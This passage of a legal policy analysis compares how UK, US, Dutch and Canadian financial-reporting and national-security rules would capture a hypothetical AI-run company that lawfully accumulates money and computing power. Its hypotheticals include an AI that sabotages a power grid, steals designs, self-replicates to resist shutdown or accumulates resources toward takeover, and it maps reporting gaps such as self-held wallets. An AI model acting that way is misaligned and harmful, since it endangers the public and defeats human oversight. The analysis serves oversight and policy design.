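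AMLA is already behind on a related task, the draft standards on the format of reports. These were due at the Commission by 10 July 2026, but AMLA's consultation on them ran until 20 September (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In June, AMLA (2026) opened another consultation, on how businesses should monitor their customers. Under the draft, businesses should detect "unusual or suspicious" activity, so a bank may still have to notice that an AI-run company behaves oddly even when it has no duty to tell the FIU.

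The guidelines on indicators will only help a bank decide whether it has a suspicion, and will not have the legal force of the present Dutch list. AMLA could include control of a company by an AI system among its indicators and update the guidelines as such companies become more common. Banks would then probably examine these customers more closely and report more of them, but each report would still have to give a reason for suspecting crime.

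## Threats to national security in the Canadian system

Canada's FIU, the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), must pass on information relevant to threats to national security, even if nobody suspects a financial crime. Banks have no matching duty. They report suspected crime and certain transactions of 10,000 Canadian dollars or more, and FINTRAC decides whether anything in those reports is relevant to national security. Information about a lawful AI-run company could therefore reach a security service even if no bank had flagged the company as a concern. But the company's activity would have to fit a 1984 definition of these threats, which covers spying, foreign interference, political violence and the overthrow of the government.

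### What a Canadian bank must report

The main reporting duties are in three sections of the *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act* (Government of Canada, 2000). Under section 7, a bank must report a completed or attempted transaction if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it is related to money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion.

In Canadian law, reasonable grounds to suspect means a reasonable possibility based on objective facts, which is less than a probability but more than a hunch. Under *Da Silva*, a UK bank employee may have to report a suspicion that is not reasonable. A Canadian employee who thought the test company's profits were too good to be honest would need some fact that pointed to an offence before having to report. Section 7 also has no equivalent of the US rule on payments that the bank cannot explain.

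Section 7.1 applies when another law already requires the bank to disclose property. The Government of Canada's version current to June 2026 refers to the Criminal Code's provision on terrorist property and to three sanctions laws. Mondaq's *Canada's New Sanctioned Property Reporting Regime Now In Force* explains that the section mostly makes the bank send FINTRAC a second report about the same property and does not generally widen the range of events that lead to a report.

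Section 9 sets the fixed triggers by requiring a bank to report any type of transaction that the government has prescribed by regulation or that the Minister of Finance has named in a directive. These directives concern dealings with particular foreign states or entities, so one could cover the foreign-directed variant of the test company. It would not cover the original company merely because an AI system runs it.

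The Act defines "threats to the security of Canada", but none of these three sections uses the phrase. A bank employee who believed a customer endangered the country could contact the security service, within the limits of the bank's duty of confidentiality. The reporting sections require a report only if the facts also suggest one of the listed offences or meet a fixed trigger.

The Act's statement of purpose also omits national security. It refers to money laundering, terrorist financing, organised crime and the protection of the financial system. The US Bank Secrecy Act, by contrast, includes national security among its purposes, though not among its reporting triggers. In Canada, national security comes up only when FINTRAC decides what to do with the information it holds.

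Reporting entities include banks, credit unions, insurers, securities firms and crypto exchanges. A crypto exchange with no office in Canada has the same duties if it directs its services at customers there. The Act does not name data-centre operators, but the government can add other types of business by regulation.

An AI system that does not operate through a company would have trouble opening a bank account. Canadian banks are not allowed to open accounts for anonymous clients, meaning clients whose identity they cannot verify or whose names are obviously fictitious. The Act recognises individuals and entities such as companies, trusts and partnerships. Software on its own is neither, so the bank would have no person or entity to verify.

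### The test company's 72 threshold reports

FINTRAC receives threshold reports on cash transactions, international electronic transfers and virtual currency that a business receives, in each case for amounts of 10,000 dollars or more. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Canada's $44 Billion Dirty Money Crisis* (2024), a commentary by a former FINTRAC employee, notes that domestic transfers are not reported to FINTRAC unless somebody finds them suspicious.

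| Flow over one year | Threshold reports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60 transfers of 50,000 received from abroad | 60 | International transfers above the amount |
| 12 transfers of 250,000 sent abroad | 12 | International transfers above the amount |
| About 300,000 card payments of about 30 | 0 | The transfer rule excludes ordinary card payments to merchants |
| One card purchase of 18,000 | 0 | The same exclusion applies |
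| 60,000 of stablecoin bought from an exchange | 0 | The exchange receives dollars and hands over virtual currency |
| Cash | 0 | The company uses none |

The total is probably 72 reports. If the company's card payment processor were abroad and paid out the takings every day, each payout would be about 25,000, so the bank would file several hundred more reports. A Canadian processor would pay by domestic transfer, which would add no reports.

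Whether a stablecoin trade must be reported depends on its direction. Stablecoins count as virtual currency under the Canadian regulations, but the report is due when a business receives virtual currency worth 10,000 or more. An exchange that sells 60,000 of stablecoin to the company receives ordinary money, so this rule does not apply. If the company later sold the coins back in one transaction, the exchange would have to report it. The rule therefore matters more for the variant that runs from its own wallet. If that business exchanged crypto-assets for dollars once a month to pay a 250,000 computing bill, the exchange would file 12 reports a year, but there might be none if the business paid its supplier directly in crypto-assets.

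For the company with a bank account, the 72 reports cover 6 million, or about 40 per cent of the money that moves through its accounts. FINTRAC would have a record of only a quarter of the company's income, because most of its customers pay by card, but of about 97 per cent of its spending before tax, including every payment for computing power. The Dutch FIU would receive one report, on the card purchase, and the UK and US FIUs might receive none. Canada's reports are the most useful of the four for finding out how much computing power AI systems are buying abroad.

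Threshold reports still would not show that an AI system is the buyer. They identify the parties and describe the payment, but those details may not distinguish the test company from a software firm with human managers. The company is recorded, but nobody has reported it as a concern.

### When FINTRAC must pass information on

Police and intelligence officers cannot search FINTRAC's reports themselves. Gérald Cossette, a former head of FINTRAC, told a parliamentary committee that the law was designed so that only FINTRAC could use the database, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The 72 reports on the test company would stay inside FINTRAC unless FINTRAC had a legal ground to disclose them.

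Section 55.1 requires FINTRAC to disclose information when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information would be relevant to threats to the security of Canada. FINTRAC must also write down its reasons. Parliament added the section in 2001, and the Government of Canada publishes a 2026 version.

The test does not mention an offence, and the information need only be relevant to a threat. A lawful payment can meet the test, for instance by showing where a suspected spy lives or who supplies his equipment. The bank need not have suspected anything, because FINTRAC can base a disclosure on threshold reports. Dutch security services also receive financial reports, but only after the Dutch FIU has found a possible link with crime.

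The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) receives the information without any further condition. FINTRAC must apply an additional test for every other recipient:

| Recipient | The information must also be relevant to |
|---|---|
| Police | An offence arising from the threat |
| Canada Border Services Agency | Certain immigration questions and offences, smuggling, or breaches of import and export controls |
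| Department of Citizenship and Immigration | Certain questions under the Citizenship Act |
| Commissioner of Canada Elections | A breach of the Canada Elections Act |
| Department of National Defence and the Canadian Forces | Their own investigations into the threat |
| Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | The Superintendent's supervision of banks and other institutions |

CSIS is the obvious recipient of information about a company that breaks no law, because the police need an offence. The financial supervisor could receive the information only if it helped the supervisor oversee an institution, such as the company's bank, and the supervisor has no general authority over the company.

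Section 55.1 also limits what FINTRAC may send. The permitted details include names, addresses, account numbers, the amount and purpose of each transaction, the source of the money, crypto addresses, and the type of device a customer used for an online payment. FINTRAC can also name a company's directors and anyone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it, describe relationships it suspects between the parties, and explain why a bank reported a transaction as suspicious.

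The drafters assumed that a person or an organisation stands behind each payment. FINTRAC may name the "person or entity" it suspects of directing a transaction, and an AI system is neither. FINTRAC may also disclose information about a company's ownership, control and structure, which is broad enough to include the fact that software makes every decision. Account balances are not on the list of information it may disclose, so CSIS could learn about the 3 million that the company spent on computing power more easily than about the 8.9 million it kept.

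### Espionage and sabotage

Section 55.1 uses the definition of a threat in section 2 of the *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (Government of Canada, 1985), which lists four kinds of activity. The definition does not generally require a human to carry out the activity, but some of the four kinds depend on a purpose or intention, which is harder to establish for an AI system.

The espionage limb covers espionage and sabotage against Canada or detrimental to its interests, as well as activities that support them. The test company sells to the public and rents computers abroad, and neither activity is espionage, sabotage or support for them.

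Direction by a foreign state would not change that on its own. But if the state used the rented computers to break into a Canadian ministry's network, the 12 payments would help support espionage. FINTRAC would then have to send CSIS its information on the payments, even though each was an ordinary purchase with a valid invoice.

An AI system with no state behind it could also meet this limb. If it disabled part of a power grid so that a data centre would receive more electricity, that would look like sabotage, and the definition does not require that a government ordered it. If it secretly copied a defence contractor's designs for its own use, that would less clearly be espionage, because the Act does not define the word, which often implies spying for a government.

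Both examples involve conduct that is almost certainly criminal, so the system would no longer be accumulating money and resources without any offence. The limb adds to an ordinary police inquiry because it covers support and preparation. Buying computing power is still lawful, but information about the purchase can be relevant before anyone has proved who carried out the attack.

### Foreign influence

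The foreign-influence limb is the best match for the foreign-directed variant. It covers foreign-influenced activities within or relating to Canada that are detrimental to Canada's interests and are also clandestine, deceptive or a threat to some person. A committee witness quoted on openparliament.ca described the conditions more loosely, treating a threat to the national interest as an alternative to deception. The Act requires harm to Canada's interests in every case, together with at least one of the other conditions.

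A foreign government that openly ran the company for profit would probably not meet the definition, because state-owned companies trade in many countries and selling to willing customers does not obviously harm Canada. If the director instead told the bank that an AI system made every decision, while officials abroad secretly sent it instructions, that would be deceptive. FINTRAC would also need reasonable grounds to suspect some harm. Using the rented computers to flood an election campaign with false messages would provide those grounds.

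The payments could look the same in all these cases, so FINTRAC would need other evidence, such as a link between one of the foreign customers and an intelligence agency, or transfers from firms with no apparent business of their own. It needs only a reasonable possibility, not proof, that the state controls the company. The regime can therefore easily cover this variant if the state hides its role and somebody finds some evidence of it.

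The original company does not fit this limb, because no foreign government or organisation influences its decisions. A foreign developer might have trained the AI system, and foreign customers and suppliers account for much of the company's business, but on an ordinary reading neither fact makes its activities "foreign influenced". The answer could change if the developer had secretly trained the system to favour a foreign government, but people abroad would then have some control over what it does. This limb fits an AI system less well the more independent the system is.

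### Violence for a political aim

The violence limb covers activities that aim at or support the threat or use of serious violence against people or property. The violence must serve a political, religious or ideological objective in Canada or a foreign state. Nothing about the test company or its foreign-directed variant suggests violence. If the foreign state used the company's profits to arm a militia, the company's payments to that state could count as support.

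The objective is the main difficulty when an AI system acts alone. If the system destroyed a rival's data centre to obtain scarce computer chips, it would be using serious violence for a commercial reason. If it threatened an attack unless parliament dropped a law on AI, its objective would be easier to describe as political. An attack to prevent its own shutdown falls between the two.

The problem largely disappears if the AI system pays human extremists, because their violence has a political objective whatever the system's goal, and the money supports it. Terrorist financing could then also be a ground for a bank's report. Financial records would be more useful here than in the other cases under this limb, because the payments themselves would be part of the evidence.

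### Overthrow of the government

The overthrow limb covers activities directed toward undermining Canada's constitutional system of government by covert unlawful acts. It also covers activities directed toward, or intended ultimately to lead to, the destruction or overthrow of that system by violence.

This part of the definition comes closest to the fear that an AI system might accumulate resources and eventually take power. The word "ultimately" means that an activity can count long before any violence happens. The activity also need not be unlawful in itself. If a system bought servers as a step towards a violent takeover, the purchases would be activities intended to lead to it. Lawful accumulation could therefore fall within the definition because of what the system meant to do with the resources, which is not possible under the UK definition of criminal property.

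But this part of the definition does not cover a government that loses control peacefully. An AI-run company might become so rich, or so important to public services, that in practice ministers could no longer oppose it. If it got there through sales, investment and contracts, it would have used neither covert unlawful acts nor violence. Many people would regard that as a threat to democratic government, but section 2 does not describe it.

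The Act also does not explain whose intention counts when no human has one. A lawyer could argue that software intends nothing, so only its developer's or director's aims are relevant. The alternative is to consider what the activity is directed toward, which an investigator might infer from the system's plans and behaviour. The second reading suits the definition's purpose better, because an attack would be just as dangerous if nobody could attribute a mental state to the attacker. However, this reading would be a new use of the provision.

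CSIS has mainly considered AI as something that hostile people might use, which is a different case from an AI system that acts for itself. A project for the service by the UBC School of Public Policy and Global Affairs (2023) set out to identify threats "enabled by AI" and described hostile actors exploiting the technology.

### Lawful advocacy, protest and dissent

The definition excludes lawful advocacy, protest and dissent, unless they are carried out together with one of the listed activities. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a minister stressed this in the House of Commons in 2015, after some reports had suggested that CSIS could act against protesters.

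The test company is outside the definition because it meets none of the limbs. The advocacy exclusion does not apply, because selling goods and renting computers are not advocacy. It would matter if the AI system spent part of its 8.9 million on a lawful campaign for weaker AI regulation. The campaign would probably qualify, since the exclusion refers to the activity, not to who carries it out. Secret direction from abroad could bring the campaign back within the definition through the foreign-influence limb.

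### What evidence would be enough

AI control, rapid growth and heavy spending on computing power would not together give FINTRAC grounds to disclose information. A harmless business could have all three, and none is an element of the definition of threats to the security of Canada. Even a system that copied itself to many providers' machines would not meet that definition just because it became hard to switch off.

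FINTRAC would need at least one fact connecting the company to sabotage, hidden foreign influence, political violence or an attempt to overthrow the government. This might be a record of the AI system planning an attack on a water company, together with payments to the host where it was building the attack software. A bank is unlikely to have that record, but the system's developer, its hosting company or a foreign intelligence service might.

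One such fact could allow FINTRAC to disclose much more information. Insight Threat Intelligence points out that FINTRAC may disclose all of a terrorism suspect's transactions even if only one or two were meant to finance terrorism, because the rest help investigators understand the suspect. Similarly, a credible link with sabotage could make all 72 reports on the test company relevant.

CSIS could also ask FINTRAC for information first, but it faces a similar limit. CSIS (2025) told the Canadian news outlet The Narwhal that it would investigate individuals only on reasonable suspicion that they were planning activities within its mandate. Neither organisation can act solely because a company lacks human control, so a FINTRAC analyst who understood exactly what the test company was would still have no ground under section 55.1 to tell CSIS.

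If CSIS received the information, it could investigate and advise the government, and it might also want to warn the data-centre operators that sell the company its computing power. The Minister of Public Safety can authorise CSIS to disclose information to outsiders when the public interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy. As of October 2025, CSIS had never used that power.

### How many disclosures concern national security

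FINTRAC no longer publishes a separate figure for security threats in its annual reports. For its first 22 years, it divided its disclosures into money laundering, terrorist financing, threats to security and combinations of these. It gave Insight Threat Intelligence the figures for later years on request.

Those figures combine terrorist financing with threats to security. The number of such disclosures rose until 2016–17 and then fell. In 2020–21 it reached its lowest level since 2012–13, and the decline over the ten years to 2023–24 was statistically significant. Insight Threat Intelligence suggests several explanations: hostile groups may use Canada less or hide their money better, FINTRAC may send fewer but fuller disclosures, and banks and FINTRAC may be poor at spotting newer threats such as foreign interference. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but if the last one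 is, banks and FINTRAC may also be poor at spotting threats from AI-run companies, which are newer still.

FINTRAC made 1,783 separate disclosures on all subjects in 2023–24. The next year it made more than 2,700, a record, according to its *2024–25 Annual Report*. Some went to several recipients, so FINTRAC sent over 6,200 packages of information in total. The report mentions threats to the security of Canada among the subjects of FINTRAC's work, alongside fraud, car theft and human trafficking. The rise could have come entirely from those other subjects, so it does not show that the earlier decline in security disclosures has ended.

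### What the auditors found

On 29 October 2026, Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, published an audit of FINTRAC covering January 2023 to February 2026. Chouiekh (2026) reports in *Auditor general finds persistent weaknesses at Canada's money laundering watchdog* that FINTRAC took an average of 112 days to deliver intelligence after a law-enforcement or national security agency raised a concern. Half of the recipients surveyed said the information came too late to be useful.

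If the test company paid its computing bills monthly, it would make three or four more payments during the 112-day delay, worth up to 1 million. The delay might be tolerable for a slow inquiry into who owns a company, but it would be more serious if the AI system were using the computers to prepare an attack or start copies of itself elsewhere.

FINTRAC replied that it had since improved its procedures and that it handles urgent cases much faster. It cited an evaluation by FATF, whose assessors had visited Canada in November 2025. In that evaluation, 40 per cent of urgent cases led to a disclosure within 10 days, and the others took 11 to 30 days. An AI-run company suspected of preparing sabotage would presumably count as urgent, but one that had merely become very large probably would not.

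Only 35 per cent of those surveyed for the audit said that intelligence FINTRAC sends without a request led to new investigations most or all of the time. Such intelligence matters most for a company nobody has noticed, because no agency would know to ask about it. The auditor general had already found in 2004 that FINTRAC's intelligence rarely prompted new criminal investigations. However, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada titled the audit *FINTRAC's Activities to Combat Money Laundering*, and the published percentages do not separate CSIS from the police. CSIS may find the information more useful, since it can use intelligence that would never support a prosecution.

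However, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in 2009, and again in a later audit, that FINTRAC had received and kept personal information that did not meet the reporting thresholds. The Office recommended that FINTRAC screen incoming reports and destroy such information as early as possible. A follow-up review in 2017 revisited the problem but did not examine disclosures to CSIS or the police. A law that required reports on lawful companies because an AI system ran them would give FINTRAC a legal basis for collecting that data, but it would also increase the information FINTRAC holds on customers who are not suspected of anything.

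### Amendments from 2024 to 2026

Recent changes have widened the reporting duties and the list of recipients. Sanctions evasion became a ground for suspicious transaction reports on 19 August 2024, as the Government of Canada's dated version of section 7 shows. Before then, a bank that suspected sanctions evasion but no laundering or terrorist financing had no duty under that section to tell FINTRAC. Section 7.1, which used to cover only terrorist property, now also covers property under sanctions laws. Both changes could affect the foreign-directed variant. If sanctions covered the state or the officials who run the company, its bank might have to file a report without considering national security.

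The amendments that took effect on 26 March 2026 are broader but less relevant to this question. From that day, section 55.1 includes the Commissioner of Canada Elections among the recipients. A bill summary on myparliament.ca lists this change alongside a requirement that all reporting entities enrol with FINTRAC, unless they already have to register. Borden Ladner Gervais' *Canada's AML Shift* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendments, adds that penalties have risen. Enrolment will help FINTRAC see which businesses should be reporting, and higher penalties may make banks more cautious, but neither gives a bank a new reason to report the test company.

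Parliament could extend the disclosure duty to AI systems without changing the reporting rules, because the reporting Act uses the CSIS Act's definition of a threat. Adding a fifth limb to that definition, covering AI systems outside effective human control, would oblige FINTRAC to pass on relevant information. The 72 transfers would already be in its database. But the same definition governs what CSIS may investigate, so the amendment would also expand the intelligence service's powers over businesses that have broken no law.

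## The test company under the four regimes compared

In a year, Canada's FIU would receive 72 mandatory reports on the test company, the Dutch FIU one, and the UK and US FIUs none. No bank would have to flag the company as a concern, and no FIU would have a legal ground for passing its data on. The table covers only the case where the company answers its bank's questions truthfully and the bank accepts the answers, so it leaves out reports that a cautious or mistaken bank might file anyway.

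| Activity in one year | UK | US | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Triggers that could apply* | *Suspected laundering or terrorist financing (section 330; Terrorism Act)* | *SAR rule; cash report* | *Indicator list* | *Suspicion (section 7); sanctioned or terrorist property (section 7.1); fixed amounts (section 9)* |
| About 300,000 card payments received | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
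| 60 transfers of 50,000 from abroad | Not recorded | Not recorded by FinCEN; the bank keeps the details | Not recorded | Recorded: 60 threshold reports (section 9) |
| 12 transfers of 250,000 abroad | Not recorded | Not recorded by FinCEN; the bank keeps the details | Not recorded | Recorded: 12 threshold reports (section 9) |
| Card purchase of 18,000 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Recorded: one report (card indicator) | Not recorded |
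| 60,000 of stablecoin bought | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| 8.9 million kept in the bank | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Variant: wallet, no bank | Reported as a concern only if an exchange suspects laundering or terrorist financing (section 330; Terrorism Act) | Reported as a concern only if an exchange suspects crime or evasion, or sees no lawful purpose (SAR rule) | Recorded only if an exchange swaps 10,000 or more for cash; reported as a concern if it has reason to assume laundering or terrorist financing (indicator list) | Recorded whenever an exchange receives 10,000 or more in crypto-assets (section 9) |
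| Variant: foreign state in control, openly | As for the original company | As for the original company | As for the original company | As for the original company, unless a ministerial directive covers the state (section 9) |
| Variant: foreign state in control, secretly | Reported as a concern if the bank suspects laundering or terrorist financing (section 330; Terrorism Act) | Reported as a concern if the bank suspects crime or cannot explain a payment (SAR rule) | One card report; reported as a concern if the bank has reason to assume laundering or terrorist financing | 72 threshold reports; passed on to CSIS if FINTRAC has grounds to suspect a threat (section 55.1) |

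The Dutch and Canadian totals depend on a few details. The Dutch total is one report if the company used a credit or prepaid card, and zero if it used a debit card. It also depends on the meaning of "a transfer of money", the English wording of the €2,000 indicator in FIU-the Netherlands' *Banks*. If that phrase covered ordinary bank transfers, the Dutch FIU would receive at least 73 reports, one more than FINTRAC, but the definition in the Dutch decree strongly supports the narrower reading, which excludes them.

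The Canadian total is based on the assumption that the company's card processor is also in Canada. It excludes card sales because FINTRAC's *Guideline 8B*, an older set of instructions, describes an exception for card payments to merchants that have an agreement with a payment service provider. Such details affect the UK and US totals less because neither country sets a reporting threshold for ordinary non-cash payments.

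None of the four FIUs would learn about the 8.9 million, and Canada's records could mislead an analyst about it. The 60 incoming transfers total 3 million, as do the 12 outgoing ones, so the 72 reports together would show a company whose spending on foreign computing power equals its foreign earnings. The reports omit the 9 million in card takings, the source of almost all the accumulation.

A foreign state changes the result mainly if it hides its role or if sanctions apply.

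### Does an existing design already capture such accumulation?

Someone looking at the Canadian column might conclude that an existing design already captures lawful AI-controlled accumulation. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The FIU receives the transaction.
2. The FIU's record shows that an AI system is in control.
3. The FIU may treat AI control as relevant to its work.
4. The FIU may pass the information to a body able to act on it.

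Premise 1 fails in the UK and the US because the test company gives banks there no reason to report. The US has a partial exception for payments that nobody can explain, but the test company can explain its payments. Premise 1 holds in the Netherlands only for the card purchase, and in Canada for 6 million in transfers, including every payment for computing power.

The Canadian regime then fails at premise 2. Its transfer report has entries for the requester, the beneficiary and any third party who gave the instructions, and FINTRAC defines each as a person or an entity. If an employee orders a payment for a company, the bank enters the employee's name and date of birth and treats the company as the third party. If the owner or chief executive orders it, the company is the requester.

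The guidance has no example of software ordering a payment on its own. The bank would probably list the company as the requester, as it would if a chief executive had sent the instruction, or else list the director. Either way, the 12 computing payments would look like those of any firm whose managers pay its bills. The director's statement that an AI system makes every decision would stay in the bank's files.

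The Dutch card report has the same weakness. A bank that reports under the subjective indicator must describe the transaction in detail and explain its suspicion, but it must report a card payment above the fixed amount even if it suspects nothing, so that report need not explain a suspicion. An analyst could learn of the AI system by asking the bank about the customer, but would first need a reason to ask.

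Reports based on suspicion would satisfy premise 2 more easily, because a UK or US bank that filed a SAR would have to explain its concern and could easily mention who or what runs the company. These reports are the most likely to reveal the AI system, but a lawful company is least likely to trigger them. Threshold reports do reach the FIU, but they leave out the AI system. A new entry on the Canadian form could record it when customers tell their bank the truth.

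Even with a better form, Canada's regime would fail at premise 3. FINTRAC could read that an AI system controlled the company and still have no ground for disclosure, because AI control is not one of the listed threats to the security of Canada. Section 55.1 lets FINTRAC include "indicators" of a threat when it discloses a transaction, and AI control might be one if other evidence suggested that a foreign government was using the system as a front. But AI control would then be evidence of foreign interference, and the case would no longer match the test company's.

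The Dutch FIU also fails at premise 3, because it examines reports for links with crime. Better UK or US reports would have much the same problem. A UK SAR concerns suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and US officials may disclose a SAR only for duties consistent with an Act aimed mainly at financial crime and terrorism.

Premise 4 presents fewer legal obstacles, though a lawful AI-run company does not reach it in any of the four countries. Canada and the Netherlands already have channels from the FIU to the security services. The UK's National Crime Agency can share information for a range of purposes, with some restrictions. For example, *Part 1 The National Crime Agency*, from a 2013 Act, limits who can receive information that the agency obtained through its tax functions. But the recipient must also be able to act on the information. The police would have no offence to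 investigate, and a security service would need to connect the company with a threat within its mandate.

The claim therefore fails for all four regimes. It comes closest to holding for the secretly foreign-directed company in Canada, where FINTRAC has the payment reports and a recipient with a suitable mandate. But the reports do not show who controls the company, so FINTRAC would need evidence from elsewhere.

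### A self-held wallet and the exchange

The variant with no bank removes most of what premise 1 relies on. Suppose customers pay in stablecoin, the AI system holds the keys to the wallet that receives the coins, and the computing suppliers accept stablecoin too. The business is then not a client of any reporting entity, and all four FIUs could receive nothing. A customer or supplier might use an exchange, but that customer or supplier would be the exchange's client, and the exchange might know little about the business.

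This changes when the business exchanges stablecoin for ordinary money. Suppose it sells 250,000 of stablecoin a month to pay its computing bills. A UK exchange would report the sales only if it suspected laundering or terrorist financing. A US exchange would also have to report them if it saw no business or apparent lawful purpose, but paying computing bills is a business purpose. The Dutch cash trigger would not apply to money paid into a bank account.

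A Canadian exchange would file 12 threshold reports, one for each sale. If it also sent the money abroad for the customer, it would probably have to file another 12, because FINTRAC applies the 10,000 rule for international transfers to money services businesses as well as banks. FINTRAC could then see both the incoming stablecoin and the payment to the computing supplier, but not any stablecoin the customer never sold.

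The US wallet proposal that FinCEN dropped in October could have covered these sales. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, the proposal would have required records from $3,000 as well as the reports above $10,000. The Treasury had already listed it as withdrawn in April 2024, and FinCEN (2026) cited the administration's deregulatory agenda when announcing the formal withdrawal. Without the rule, no US reports on the wallet business are mandatory unless an exchange finds something suspicious.

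A stablecoin issuer may also have reporting duties. In April 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed rules for US issuers in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (Federal Register, 2026). The proposal distinguishes the primary market, where an issuer deals directly with its customers, from the secondary market, where other people trade the coins or pay each other with them. According to *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), issuers would have to file SARs only for primary-market activity, but would have to block, freeze and reject certain transactions in both markets.

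An issuer could therefore be technically able to freeze coins in the AI system's wallet but have no duty to file a SAR about the wallet's payments. Its blocking duty covers transactions that break the law, so it would not apply to the test business. If the business redeemed its coins directly with the issuer, the SAR duty could apply, but the issuer would need grounds for suspicion, as an exchange would.

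A business that still has a company and a director can pass the exchange's identity check, but software with no legal person behind it cannot. Dutch banks and exchanges must report intended transactions as well as completed ones, and FIU-Nederland gives a customer's refusal to identify themselves as an example of a reason to report under the subjective indicator. A failed application by an AI system might therefore lead to a report, but only because the exchange suspected a criminal behind the software.

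The wallet could reveal more than the bank account in one respect. On a public blockchain, anyone can see an address's payments and balance, but not who controls it. If an exchange linked the wallet's address to the business, an analyst could look back through the address's earlier payments. FINTRAC can disclose sending and receiving addresses, so a single report might lead CSIS to a record of the whole accumulation if the business used only that address and FINTRAC had a legal ground to disclose it. The 72 reports on the company with a bank account contain nothing comparable.

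### What an uneasy bank may report

In the second hard case, the bank has read the director's statement, checked the invoices and concluded that the company is honest. It still thinks someone in government should know that an AI system has 8.9 million and buys large amounts of computing power.

The bank's unease does not create a duty to report in any of the four countries. The Canadian bank must file its 72 threshold reports and the Dutch bank its card report, but they would have to file these even if they had no worries. The countries differ in what the bank may do voluntarily.

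**United States.** A US bank may file a voluntary SAR on a suspicious transaction that it thinks could be relevant to a violation of a law or regulation. Under the eCFR text, the violation need not be a crime and the transaction need not reach $5,000. A bank that thought the company might be breaking a licensing rule could therefore report it, and the SAR rule would protect the bank from liability. If the bank saw no possible violation, it could not file a voluntary SAR or rely on that protection. The SAR secrecy rule does not itself forbid a bank to disclose the underlying facts and documents, but other duties to the customer could still apply.

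**United Kingdom.** One of the UK's several reporting routes is section 337 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. According to the Act's official notes, it protects people who voluntarily disclose information about money laundering that they come across at work, even outside the regulated sector. An employee of a data-centre operator or an accountant giving free advice could therefore use it. Under *Part 7 Money Laundering*, the protection requires knowledge or suspicion of laundering, or reasonable grounds for either, so it does not help a bank that has ruled laundering out.

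The *Crime and Courts Act 2013* has a broader rule. According to its official notes, anyone may give the National Crime Agency information for the purposes of any of the agency's functions. vLex's text of the Act describes those functions as fighting organised and serious crime, and collecting and sharing information relevant to that work. The bank would not need to suspect a particular offence. It might argue that a rich, uncontrolled AI system could one day be used in serious crime, but that argument is strained because the company's conduct has so far been lawful.

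A UK bank could also go directly to the Security Service. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets a person give information to the intelligence services for the purposes of their functions, which for the Security Service include protecting national security. Despite the Act's title, the information need not concern terrorism. This is probably the UK route that best fits the bank's concern, but it bypasses the financial reporting system and the bank has no duty to use it.

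**Netherlands.** The Dutch system offers less room for a voluntary report outside the indicators. A bank that wanted to report anyway might rely on the government's business portal, which describes unusual transactions more broadly than the official list. But if it had honestly ruled out laundering and terrorist financing, it would have no suspicion to explain. In practice, the low standard of "reason to assume" gives Dutch banks some leeway, but only if they have at least a slight suspicion of crime.

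**Canada.** A bank may contact CSIS within the limits of its duty of confidentiality. It cannot file a suspicious transaction report just because it is worried about AI control, since section 7 requires reasonable grounds to suspect one of the listed offences. FINTRAC would therefore have data on the company's large foreign transfers but would not know why the bank was worried, while CSIS might hear about the worry without seeing the transfers. CSIS could ask FINTRAC for the data, but FINTRAC would still need a ground under section 55.1 to disclose it.

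A bank with no suitable way to report its concern may prefer to close the account. That would reduce the bank's risk, but the company could then move to a bank that asks fewer questions or to a self-held wallet. The state would then know less about the company than if the first bank had kept it as a customer.

### Records that someone may search later

A defender of Canada's system could reply that these failures matter less than they seem. Nobody can tell today which AI-run company will cause trouble, so the state should record large payments now and search the records when it has a reason.

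This is a serious argument, as computing payments show. Suppose the test company behaves lawfully for two years and its AI system then attacks a power grid. Investigators would need to know quickly where the system runs. Banks must send each transfer report to FINTRAC within five business days, so FINTRAC would probably already have the names of the company's foreign computing suppliers. Although the earlier payments were lawful, section 55.1 would let FINTRAC disclose them once they were relevant to suspected sabotage.

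Reports filed without suspicion have also helped in criminal cases. O'Donoghue (2026), in *FIU Netherlands highlights how crypto transaction reports contribute to criminal probes*, describes a customer who received large amounts of cryptocurrency and moved them into a personal bank account. The crypto firm filed an "objective report" because the transactions exceeded €10,000, and the Dutch FIU used the case to show how such reports can help investigators. However, the case concerned suspected laundering, so investigators had a crime to look for, and it provides little evidence about the value of records on lawful companies.

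An investigator who has the test company's name can find its 72 transfers in those records, but cannot search for every company that an AI system controls, because the reports have no field recording AI control. A search for large payments to data-centre operators might return the company among many software firms with human managers, and it is unclear whether FINTRAC's analysts would notice it there.

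The lack of central records also matters less than the gap between 72 reports and none suggests, because a US bank would already hold details of all 72 of the test company's transfers. Each exceeds the $3,000 record-keeping threshold that EconoTimes reports. Under *Reports of transactions with foreign financial agencies*, the Treasury can issue a regulation requiring financial institutions to report such transactions, including some from before they received notice. For those earlier transactions, it can ask only for information that the institutions already had to keep or kept in the ordinary course of business.

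The United States could therefore obtain much of the information about the company's foreign transfers that FINTRAC receives automatically, but it would get it later and would first have to issue a regulation and decide which institutions and payments to cover. So Canada's central records are most valuable when speed matters or when nobody knows which bank the company uses. In a slow inquiry into a known company, its bank's records could be nearly as useful.

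Central records also have drawbacks. The high-risk-country indicator showed how reports with no link to crime can take up an FIU's capacity, though Canada's 10,000 threshold keeps out small payments. According to DutchNews (2026), the Dutch national audit office found in March that the country's banks spend huge sums on anti-money-laundering checks without clear evidence that the system works. The office put the amount laundered in the Netherlands at €15 billion to €20 billion a year and said that strict controls do not always lead to useful investigations. Its findings concern the whole Dutch system, so they do not show that threshold reports in particular are useless, but they are a reason not to assume that more data will be valuable later.

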